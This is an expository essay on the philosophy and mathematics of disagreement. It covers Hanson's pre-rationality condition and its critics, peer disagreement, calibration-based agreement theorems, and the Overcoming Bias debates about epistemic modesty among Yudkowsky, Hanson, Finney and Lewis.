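Only the person's own prior appears on the right-hand side, so once she knows it, she learns nothing more about *E* from other people's priors. But her own prior is very informative, because she must think that *E* really was 60% likely in situations where it gives *E* a probability of 0.6, and 40% likely in situations where it gives 0.4.

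Hanson's example is a gene for optimism. Suppose people with one version of the gene start out giving a new business a 60% chance of survival, and people with the other version give it 40%. Mary inherits the optimistic version and her brother the pessimistic one. If Mary is pre-rational, she must believe that the business would have had only a 40% chance if the two of them had inherited each other's versions. She would have to believe that her genes are correlated with the business's prospects, and that her brother's are correlated with them only through their connection with hers.

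But by Mendel's laws, each sibling's version of the gene is a random draw that has nothing to do with the business. If Mary accepts this, she must give the business the same chance in both cases. She therefore cannot at once be pre-rational, accept Mendel's laws and let her prior depend on the gene. Mary learned about Mendel long after she was born, but the argument still works if everything in it is conditional on such background knowledge.

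Two pre-rational people with different priors must therefore disagree about where priors come from, and each must think their own prior had a special origin. Hanson applies the same reasoning to two astronomers with the same data who disagree about whether the universe is finite. Neither can believe that, whatever the size of the universe, nature was as likely to have switched their priors as not. He also applies it to culture, where standard theories give little reason to think some children are better than others at copying the most truthful adults. The argument requires each person's beliefs to be consistent, but doesn't require people to agree with each other first.

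### Objections to pre-rationality

Wei Dai (2009), in *Re-understanding Robin Hanson's "Pre-Rationality"*, worked through a simpler case. An AI program has a prior about one coin toss, and its programmer tosses another coin to decide whether that prior gives heads a 60% or a 40% chance. Suppose the program gets the 60% prior and then learns how it was chosen. Because the two tosses are independent, the program calculates that heads would have had a 60% chance even if it had been given the 40% prior. Pre-rationality requires a 40% chance in that case, and the program can satisfy it only by wrongly treating the tosses as connected.

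In the comments, Hanson suggested that the program should change its prior to whatever the condition implies. Dai replied that it would only get the same prior back, because its pre-prior also gives heads 60%. This is a serious gap, because the program can use the condition to detect that something is wrong but has to fix it with a pre-prior that has the same fault.

Another commenter questioned whether people need to respect the priors they might have had. In his example, a lottery decides whether a sensible or a superstitious person gets to build a program. The sensible person's program gives a lottery ticket a one-in-a-thousand chance of winning, and knows that the superstitious person's program would have given it one in ten. It seems reasonable for the sensible person's program to think the other would have been mistaken. Hanson agreed that someone who thinks this way is not pre-rational,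 but said he mainly wanted to support a claim about people who are not crazy and who commonly believe that the others are not crazy either.

That narrows the argument a good deal, because people with unusual priors often say this about the upbringing they might have had. Hanson must also assume that neither person's prior came from a faulty source, or at least that they can't tell whose did. This is plausible for two siblings with different versions of a gene, but less so for a geologist arguing with someone who grew up in a doomsday cult.

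In *Reflections on Pre-Rationality* (2009), Dai argued that the same reasoning would apply to values. If people should treat their priors as facts they have learned about themselves, perhaps they should treat their values the same way, and then rational people would all have much the same values. Hanson answered that values are about the person, while beliefs are about the world and so should not change when only the believer changes. Dai suspected that the line between the objective and the subjective falls elsewhere. Hanson's answer seems good enough for the siblings, since whether a business survives does not depend on which of them is judging its chances.

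Abram Demski (2018), in *Confusions Concerning Pre-Rationality*, shared Hanson's intuition that something is wrong with the program in Dai's example, but did not see how the argument could persuade it. Since nobody has a pre-prior, he found it unclear why anyone should care about a condition that mentions one. He also agreed with Dai that Hanson had not explained how to become pre-rational. Hanson replied that rationality is too hard a problem to solve all at once, and that he was adding one more constraint. Demski accepted that it was too early to demand a full account, but said that a lasting failure to find one would count against the condition.

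An obvious repair is for the siblings to average their priors. Pre-rationality does not require this, because any prior that ignores the gene satisfies it, whether it is 50% or 90%. One of Demski's readers asked why anyone should swap one questionable number for another. Suppose that people roll a die at birth for each proposition and take a tenth of the result as their prior. The average prior, 0.35, is no better informed than any single roll, but it is more accurate on average. If the proposition is false, people who keep their own roll have an expected squared error of 0.15, while 0.35 has a squared error of 0.12. If the proposition is true, the errors are 0.45 and 0.42. Averaging removes the random scatter but not any bias that people share.

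The argument about accidents is still a good one. If John and Mary can trace a difference in their priors to chance, and neither has independent evidence of being the luckier one, then neither has good reason to prefer their own prior. This applies to differences caused by genes as well as by the accidents of mood and framing that Cowen and Hanson describe. The argument does not prove that all rational people have the same prior.

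### Doubts about how others reason

Even with a common prior, the theorem can fail if people are unsure how others update. Lederman illustrates this with six equally likely states and two people, Arnheim and Diotima, who each estimate the probability that the state is 1 or 6. Arnheim learns whether the state is in {1, 2, 3} or {4, 5, 6}. Diotima learns whether it is in {1, 2} or {3, 4, 5, 6}. She conditions correctly in states 1 and 2, but in the other four she would wrongly give state 6 a probability of 1/2 and states 3, 4 and 5 a probability of 1/6 each.

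Suppose the true state is 1. Arnheim gives the event a probability of 1/3, as he would in any state. Diotima correctly gives it 1/2, but because of her mistake she would also say 1/2 in every other state, so Arnheim learns nothing from her answer. If she always conditioned correctly, she would have said 1/4 in states 3 to 6. Arnheim would then have inferred from her answer of 1/2 that the state was 1 or 2, and he would have moved to 1/2. As it is, they still disagree, even though their opinions are common knowledge and both have reasoned correctly in this state.

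Near-common knowledge limits this kind of disagreement. Let *b* be the prior probability, within the common set, that Diotima updates wrongly. Arnheim's estimate is the event's probability over the whole common set, and Diotima's is its probability over the part where she updates correctly, so their estimates can differ by at most *b*. In Lederman's example, *b* is 2/3 and the gap is 1/6. If *b* were 1%, the gap could be at most one percentage point.

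But *b* has to be small across the whole common set, and Arnheim and Diotima's confidence in each other today isn't enough to ensure that. Lederman similarly points out that two people can know which prior they share, know that they both know it, and so on for any finite number of steps, and still agree to disagree.

With real people, *b* is unlikely to be tiny, so the relevant theory is Hanson's result about Bayesian wannabes, who make errors. Over the common set, Diotima's estimates are 1/6 too high on average, which is exactly the size of the disagreement. Neither person makes an error on this occasion, but they disagree only because Diotima would have made one on other occasions.

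Lederman's most lifelike example has two people called Yes and Maybe. Yes is certain of some claim, and would be certain of it even if it were false. Maybe is unsure. The claim is true, so neither has a false belief, and each knows the other's opinion. Their confidence in the claim differs by the probability Maybe gives to Yes being mistaken, which can be large.

Yes knows, though, that she would feel just as certain if she were wrong. She can stay certain only by treating the claim itself as her evidence, rather than the fact that it seems certain to her. Philosophers who write about disagreement are divided over whether people may do this.

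### Disagreement between peers

Philosophers call two people epistemic peers on a question if they are equally well informed about it and equally good at thinking it through. In David Christensen's best-known example, two friends with equally good records at mental arithmetic each work out everyone's share of a restaurant bill, and one gets $43 while the other gets $45. Christensen thinks each should become about as confident in the other's answer as in her own.

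Adam Elga defends the same policy, known as the equal weight view, by describing what would happen without it. Someone who favored her own answer in every dispute with a friend could conclude each time that the friend had probably made the mistake. After many disputes, she would have what looked like evidence that she was the better judge, even though she had never checked any of the answers.

Weatherson's *Disagreements, Philosophical and Otherwise* quotes Elga's general rule for how a person should respond when a friend disagrees with her. Her probability for the disputed claim should equal the one she would have given it before she considered the claim, conditional on what she has since learned about how she and her friend each came to judge it. If she expected beforehand that they would be right equally often when they disagreed, she should now think each of them equally likely to be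 right. The rule requires only that her opinions be consistent over time, so it supports something like Cowen and Hanson's conclusion without a common prior. But it requires her to give equal weight only to people she already regarded as peers, and someone with a self-favoring prior will not regard many people that way.

Thomas Kelly objects that the equal weight view leaves out the original evidence. Suppose the evidence supports a probability of 20%. Alice reads it correctly and says 20%, while Bob misreads it and says 80%. Under equal weight, both should move to 50%, even though only Bob made a mistake. If both had misread it and said 80%, they would apparently be justified in staying there, because they would have no difference to split. Kelly first argued that Alice could stand by her reasoning. He later allowed that Bob's opinion is some evidence, which she should weigh with the rest,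 so she might move toward his view, but less than halfway.

Christensen answers that the equal weight view covers only how to respond to a disagreement, and does not turn bad reasoning into good. Kelly's position also gives people little practical help. Bob, like Alice, thinks he read the evidence correctly, so he will stand by his reasoning too. Kelly may still be right that Alice's opinion is better justified, but neither she nor Bob can use this to find out which of them read the evidence correctly.

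Ralph Wedgwood argues that a person may trust her own intuitions in a way that she cannot trust other people's, because hers can guide her beliefs directly, while other people's can do so only through her beliefs about them. His reason is that everyone has to begin by trusting something. He doesn't have to say that her intuitions are more reliable because they are hers, so his view may only appear to conflict with indexical independence. The argument is most persuasive for basic moral intuitions, where nobody can check the answers. It is much less persuasive for the friends with the restaurant bill, who have good evidence about how reliable they both are.

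The equal weight view also seems to apply to itself. Weatherson points out that its supporters cannot deny that Kelly and Wedgwood are their peers merely because the two disagree with them. The view would be trivial if people could dismiss anyone who rejected an argument they found compelling. Its supporters therefore seem bound to take seriously the possibility that it is false.

### Agreement without a common prior

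People who share no prior may still have a record of past forecasts. A forecaster is calibrated if, for example, it rains on 70% of the days when she gives rain a 70% chance. In *Tractable Agreement Protocols*, Collina, Goel and colleagues (2024) proved agreement theorems that use calibration in place of Bayesian reasoning from a common prior. Two forecasters face a long series of cases. In each case they exchange estimates until they roughly agree, and then they learn the outcome. Each forecaster must be calibrated even within the group of cases where the other has just given a particular estimate.

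The cases in which Alice says 30% and Bob then says 50% show why this is enough. If Bob is calibrated on these cases, the event happens in half of them. His average squared error is then 0.25 and Alice's is 0.29, and the difference is the square of the gap between their forecasts. Each further round of large disagreements reduces the error again. As in Aaronson's argument, this cannot go on for long, so large disagreements must soon become rare. This argument uses actual frequencies where Aaronson's uses the prior.

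The theorems make no assumption about how outcomes arise. Practical algorithms can meet the calibration conditions, whereas exact Bayesian updating is often infeasible. *Collaborative Prediction* (2025) extends the approach to pooling information. Two parties who see different facts about the same cases can exchange only their predictions and still predict better than either could alone, and the amount they need to exchange does not grow with the complexity of the data. Bayesians satisfy all the conditions, so the results apply to them too.

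A track record can also settle some arguments about priors. If Mary's forecasts contain useful information and John ignores them, his own forecasts will be miscalibrated. For example, when her forecast is lower than his, the truth will on average be lower than he predicted. He cannot blame this on Mary's prior, because the errors are in his own forecasts.

However, this requires a record on many similar questions whose answers eventually become known. Weather forecasters and doctors often have such a record, but people arguing about religion or morality do not. Someone might judge them by their record on other subjects, but people with different priors can disagree about how much that record should count.

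## Whether one should defer to those who disagree

Near the end of their paper, Cowen and Hanson consider when a reader who accepts their argument and wants to be meta-rational may disagree with someone. Being cleverer or better informed is not enough, because a less able truth-seeker would already have deferred, ending the disagreement. If the disagreement persists, at least one of the two is probably self-deceived. The reader therefore has to ask how sure they can be that the truth-seeking part of them currently has more control than the other person's does.

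One answer is never to assume that you are more meta-rational than anyone else. But you can't agree with everyone, since other people disagree among themselves. Taking a middle position doesn't settle the matter either, because the middle can be defined in several ways. If three people put the chance of something at 1%, 2% and 90%, the median is 2% and the mean is 31%.

Cowen and Hanson would ideally like a model of self-deception that people could use to infer where the evidence lies, given the spread of opinions on a topic. More modestly, they suggest looking for signs of self-deception and disagreeing only with those who show them more strongly than you do. Psychologists have found that self-deceivers tend to have more self-esteem and less depression, and that people judge an action less honestly after choosing it than before. Other commonly suggested signs are self-interest, emotional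 arousal, an inability to give supporting arguments, and an unwillingness to consider opposing ones.

Cowen and Hanson warn that this advice is easy to abuse. A self-deceiver can call one opponent too emotional and the next too ignorant, picking whichever sign is convenient. They concede that looking for signs of self-deception may be no easier than continuing to discuss the original topic, and they offer no general recipe. Choosing the signs before the argument starts would help a little. But people who refuse to consider opposing arguments are unlikely to notice that they are doing so. The psychological findings are also averages, so an opponent's cheerfulness is hardly a reason to dismiss their view.

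Cowen and Hanson ended the 2002 draft by disagreeing about whether people can change. Cowen doubted it. Hanson was more hopeful, and saw promise in effort, outside aids and betting markets, where anyone who thinks the odds are wrong can bet against them. They end the 2004 version instead by hoping that readers will become a bit more wary of their own judgment.

### The modesty argument

Hanson started the blog Overcoming Bias in November 2006, and within weeks its contributors were arguing about how far to defer. Some of them already knew the paper well, including Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and artificial intelligence, and the cryptographer Hal Finney, both of whom Cowen and Hanson thank in its acknowledgments.

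In December 2006 Yudkowsky described what he called the modesty argument, a policy that he thought Hanson favored but that he himself was suspicious of. Under this policy, if two people have heard each other's reasons and still disagree about a simple matter of fact, each should move toward the other's estimate until they agree.

A mathematical argument favors compromise. Suppose Yudkowsky gives natural selection a 99% chance of being true and a creationist gives it 1%. If it is true, their squared errors are about 0.0001 and 0.98, which average 0.49. If both moved to 50%, each would have a squared error of 0.25. The averages are the same if natural selection is false. Compromising therefore lowers the pair's average error whichever of them is right, and a person who had no idea which of the two they were would be wise to agree to it.

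Yudkowsky granted that compromise improves the pair's average score, but denied that this determines what either person should believe. If he is right, compromising raises his own error from almost nothing to 0.25. He might compromise as a favor to the creationist, but he still would not think creationism had an even chance of being true.

He also thought that the modesty argument misuses Aumann's theorem. Accurate maps of a city agree with one another, but someone who stays indoors and draws five matching maps has learned nothing about the city. Similarly, Bayesians agree as a by-product of trying to be accurate, so people who only copy the agreement leave out the reasoning that produced it.

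The modesty argument relies heavily on symmetry, since the creationist is just as sure that Yudkowsky is the fool. Yudkowsky answered that a dreamer may also feel sure of being awake, but that this gives people who are awake no reason to doubt that they are. His most down-to-earth example was a recent billing dispute between the phone company Verizon and a customer named George. George tried to explain that .002 dollars per kilobyte is not the same as .002 cents, but five levels of staff, up to the floor manager, told him his bill was correct. Yudkowsky did not believe George should have started to doubt his arithmetic.

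These cases are good evidence against a rule of always moving toward the other person. They are weaker evidence against Cowen and Hanson, who, as one commenter pointed out with a page citation, advised people to look for signs of who is more reliable. George had such signs. Anyone can check the arithmetic, and another commenter noted that the staff were all relying on the same computer display, so their five opinions were worth little more than one. The staff also had a motive to be wrong, since admitting the mistake might have meant cutting many other customers' bills by 99%.

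### Hanson's replies

Yudkowsky had asked what people should do instead of disagreeing. Hanson replied that one can fault a belief without knowing how to find the right one. If somebody gives a claim a probability of .3 and its negation .9, we can object that the two don't sum to 1. We might suggest scaling them down to .25 and .75. The right numbers may in some cases be .3 and .7, but that wouldn't justify the original pair. Hanson likewise suggested moving to a middle opinion to show that reasonable alternatives to disagreement exist.

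The analogy between disagreement and incoherent probabilities is fair up to a point. A person whose probabilities sum to 1.2 has certainly made a mistake and can fix it alone. When two people disagree, the theory implies that at least one of them has made a mistake, but it may be only one. George can accept this about his disagreement with Verizon and still reasonably leave it to Verizon to change position.

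Hanson's other reply is harder to answer. He granted that one side is sometimes obviously wrong, but asked how anyone can tell that they are in such a case. The impression of being obviously right is very unreliable, since people on both sides of most arguments have it. Hanson said that until we have reason to think we make this mistake less often than others do, we should dismiss opponents less often than we are first inclined to. He remarked that Verizon is probably right in most of its disputes with customers. George's story became famous because he was right, so it is weak evidence of how often customers who feel as sure as he did are mistaken.

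On creationism, Hanson said that he usually had to go with the rough middle of expert opinion, but admitted that it was hard to say who the experts were. A commenter asked why he should stop at any particular group. If science PhDs are better judges than college graduates, members of elite scientific societies may be better still, and Nobel laureates even better. The commenter proposed narrowing the group until the extra random error from its smaller size outweighs the gain in quality. This makes the size of the group an empirical question, but people can still disagree about which qualifications to narrow it by.

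Yudkowsky ended up close to where he had started. He would use his own judgment to decide when to defer, even though he knew it might be biased in his favor. He thought always deferring would be much worse, but admitted that he could not fully explain where the modesty argument fails.

### Two coins and a rabbi

Finney had often urged people to agree more, but he did not think the modesty argument followed from Aumann's theorem. His counterexample involves two fair coins that both land heads. Alice sees only the first coin, Bob sees only the second, and each announces a 1/2 chance that both are heads. Either would have said 0 after seeing tails, so each can infer that the other saw heads. Both then raise their estimates to 1, whereas averaging would have left them at 1/2.

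Yudkowsky pointed out that he was talking about people who disagree, while Alice and Bob start with the same number. Finney therefore changed the example so that both know the first coin has a 60% chance of landing heads. Alice sees it land heads and says 50%, because the other coin is fair. Bob sees the fair coin land heads and says 60%. They now disagree, and a compromise would be between 50% and 60%. But each can still infer what the other saw, so both should move to 100%.

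The same thing happens in less extreme cases. Suppose two people start by treating every possible bias of a coin as equally likely, and each then tosses it eight times and gets six heads. Each puts the chance of heads on the next toss at 7/10. Once each learns that the other got the same estimate from eight different tosses, both should move to 13/18, or about 72%, because 12 heads in 16 tosses is stronger evidence of a biased coin than six in eight. People who combine forecasts sometimes push the average further from 50% for this reason.

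A Bayesian asks what the other person must have seen to say what they said. The answer can move the Bayesian toward the other person's opinion, past it, or away from it. When two people who seem equally reliable cannot reconstruct each other's evidence, they can fall back on splitting the difference. That may be sensible, but Aumann's theorem does not imply that they should.

Finney raised a different problem in *Modesty in a Disagreeable World*, a post on Overcoming Bias. He began with a joke about a village rabbi who hears a man accuse his neighbor of stealing pears. "You're right," says the rabbi. The neighbor gives his side, and the rabbi tells him that he is right too. The rabbi's wife objects that they can't both be right, and he tells her that she is also right.

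Someone who follows the modesty argument too literally will behave like the rabbi. Suppose a person with no strong opinion on an issue is about to talk to one of two committed partisans. The partisan knows more about the issue and has stuck to one view despite knowing that others reject it, so the neutral person expects the partisan to persuade them. But they would expect the same of the other partisan. Hanson's result on the unpredictability of disagreement implies that this is irrational, because anyone who can foresee which way a conversation will move them should already have changed their view in that direction.

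Finney concluded that the neutral person was wrong to expect to be persuaded. If the two were certain to end up agreeing, and the neutral person could not predict which way their own opinion would move, the partisan would have to be as likely to give way as to win. The partisan's long commitment makes that hard to believe. So the partisan is probably irrational or dishonest, or thinks that opponents are, and in each case Aumann's theorem does not apply to the conversation.

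Two rational, honest partisans could still disagree if each distrusted the other. Finney imagined an "honest broker" whom both partisans trust and who trusts them both. The broker would come to agree with each in turn, perhaps over several rounds, until the partisans agreed with each other. Real disputes persist even among people who know and trust many of the same third parties, which makes their persistence seem even stranger.

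Finney concluded that neither the theorem nor the modesty argument offers much practical guidance, because most controversies have able people on both sides. You therefore have no special reason to believe the one you are talking to, and you have to decide on other grounds. This seems right about single conversations, but his reasoning leaves room for another kind of deference, which is to take account of how opinion divides among everyone who knows the subject. A neutral person who had already done this would learn little from meeting one more partisan with a familiar view.

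### Two students of the theory

In late 2008 Hanson and Yudkowsky held a long debate on Overcoming Bias about the future of artificial intelligence. Yudkowsky thought that a single AI system might improve itself so fast that it outstripped the rest of the world. Hanson expected slower progress, shared among many competitors. The book of their collected posts includes some on disagreement itself, such as Yudkowsky's "True Sources of Disagreement" and "The Mechanics of Disagreement". They did not reach agreement, and near the end Hanson titled a post "What Core Argument?" The book's postscript opens with a post on a subject they did agree about, freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them.

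Yudkowsky and Hanson knew the theory as well as almost anyone, and each had every chance to hear the other's arguments. Their failure to agree supports Cowen and Hanson's observation that learning the theory does not stop people from disagreeing. It is less useful as a test of honesty. Yudkowsky had announced two years earlier that he did not accept a general duty to move toward an opponent's view, so he was not breaking a rule he professed. Hanson had criticized disagreement in general, but he had also allowed that people can have independent evidence about who is more reliable, and an outsider cannot easily tell whether he had enough such evidence here.

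### The dispute of 2017

Yudkowsky returned to the subject in 2017 with a longer attack on what he now called modest epistemology. He wrote that Cowen and Hanson had extended Aumann's result to various weaker assumptions. But their joint paper reviews extensions that other theorists had proved, such as Monderer and Samet's on common belief, and a few that Hanson had proved alone, such as the one about Bayesian wannabes. Together, Cowen and Hanson added the argument about honesty.

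Yudkowsky thought that supporters of modesty were following an unstated rule. Under this rule, people must describe their own method of thinking in very general terms, such as "a method that its user thinks is good", and assume that they are as fallible as the average person who fits the description. They may not consider anything more specific, such as having studied probability or practiced forecasting. If a third of the moments when people believe they are awake occur in dreams, the rule implies that you should now put the chance that you are asleep at 33%. Yudkowsky objected that probability theory requires people to use all their evidence, including evidence about how they think.

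He also asked supporters of modesty why they didn't believe in God, as most people do. One answered, "Just no." Yudkowsky replied that anyone entitled to say this about God is relying on their own judgment about when to defer, which modesty was supposed to forbid. When people objected that a crackpot could claim the same right, he said that crackpots can misuse any rule. Cowen and Hanson had made a similar point about their own advice on self-deception, and it made them more cautious. Yudkowsky instead took it as a reason to stop trying to design rules that crackpots cannot abuse.

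He does defer to some people. He and a colleague, Anna Salamon, once disagreed about how to teach people to ignore sunk costs, the money or effort they cannot recover. He wanted to write a careful script for volunteers to follow, while she wanted to improvise a session and see what happened. He heard her reasons, trusted his own judgment, and spent about two months on a script that failed. Afterwards he concluded that he was no better than Salamon at judging which of them was thinking more clearly, and he became reluctant to disagree with her once she had heard him out. He noted that trusting the person with the better public record would have favored him, since he was then the better-known teacher.

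The physician Gregory Lewis defended modesty in the same year. He argued that your confidence in nearly any claim should depend mainly on how confident your epistemic peers and superiors are, and that your own view should count for no more than any one peer's. One of his examples is a mother who plans to make easy money by betting that Google's share price will fall. Because Lewis counts only peers and superiors, he doesn't have to defer to a majority of people about God, but he does need a way to identify those peers and superiors.

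*Epistemic modesty* (2017) makes a similar argument, written before its author had seen Lewis's. The argument supports the equal weight view with an imagined "evil twin" who reasons exactly as well as you do, so you are both equally likely to have missed something.

Replying to his critics, Lewis narrowed the dispute to whether there are many subjects on which the recognized experts do so badly that a careful outsider could beat them, and whether outsiders can reliably tell which subjects these are. He thought the record of Yudkowsky's circle counted against its members, since experts on topics such as theism and animal consciousness were usually unimpressed by their arguments. One of Yudkowsky's defenders thought the record was very strong and counted against modesty. Each side was judging the record by its own views on the original questions. The disagreement about facts had turned into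 one about who makes more errors, much as Hanson's theorem about Bayesian wannabes would lead one to expect.

Forecasting tournaments provide a more neutral record because the outcomes eventually become known. A reader suggested that Yudkowsky enter one, since the average of many forecasts usually beats nearly every individual forecaster. Others replied that some people, known as superforecasters, do better than most participants year after year. Both findings seem sound, and they are compatible. People should usually give the average a lot of weight. Someone with a long record of beating other forecasters has good reason to give those forecasters less weight, but few people who feel sure of themselves in an argument have such a record.

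### Impressions and beliefs

Deferring can damage the evidence that other people rely on. Lewis gives an example in which Adam puts the chance of something at 0.8 and Beatrice puts it at 0.4. Beatrice is modest, so she averages the two and reports 0.6. Charlie judges the evidence for himself and gets 0.4. If he averages his figure with their reports, he gets (0.8 + 0.6 + 0.4)/3 = 0.6, which counts part of Adam's opinion twice because Beatrice's report already includes it. The average of the three independent judgments is (0.8 + 0.4 + 0.4)/3, or about 0.53.

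Ideal Bayesians avoid this problem because they can work out how much of Beatrice's announcement came from Adam. Ordinary people can't, so Lewis proposed that they keep two estimates of how likely a claim is, one based on their own reading of the evidence and one that also allows for everybody else's views. Some of his readers already called the first an impression and the second a belief. One reader traced the distinction to a 2008 post by Finney on Overcoming Bias and the discussion in its comments, which included Yudkowsky and Salamon.

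Beatrice should then tell people that her impression is 0.4 and her belief is 0.6. Charlie can average the impressions, and Beatrice can act on her belief. Reporting both also removes one reason for resisting modesty, the fear that independent thinking will disappear if everyone defers. A scientist can develop an unpopular theory and argue for it in public while admitting that it is probably wrong.

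Yudkowsky had been skeptical of scientists who say this. He had seen at least two people encounter the modesty argument, decide that science benefits when researchers pursue their own theories, and carry on exactly as before. He thought that if they had really accepted the argument, they should have become much less hopeful of success and changed their plans. The two numbers make this easier to check, because a person who reports a belief of 5% and still devotes a career to the theory needs to explain why. There may be a good reason, such as a very large benefit to science if the theory is true.

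### The paper's influence

"Are Disagreements Honest?" most clearly influenced Aaronson's work on how long agreement takes. He said in the interview *An Evening With The Philosophical Muser #9* that he first came across Aumann's theorem in the paper, on Hanson's website, in about 2003. He assumed he had misunderstood the theorem, then began to look for loopholes.

The assumption of a common prior seemed an obvious loophole, but he said the paper's argument from indexical independence "completely rocked my world". He therefore turned to the length of the conversation, which proved to be no loophole either. The 2004 version of the paper in turn cites his result.

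Aaronson also gave his own reason for doubting that people disagree only because they start from different assumptions. In a talk, *The Communication Cost of Agreement*, he pointed out that if that were so, they should be able to say, "I don't accept your axioms, but if I did, I would accept your conclusion." In his experience, even that much agreement is rare outside mathematics.

Yudkowsky also openly drew on the paper, naming it when he attacked modesty in 2006 and citing it again in 2017. Econlib (2015), an economics website, quoted the paper at length as a summary of the theoretical case against agreeing to disagree, and adopted its term "meta-rational". The link to Lewis is less direct. He joined a debate that Hanson and Yudkowsky had begun, but he framed his position in terms of epistemic peers, a term used by philosophers who write about disagreement.
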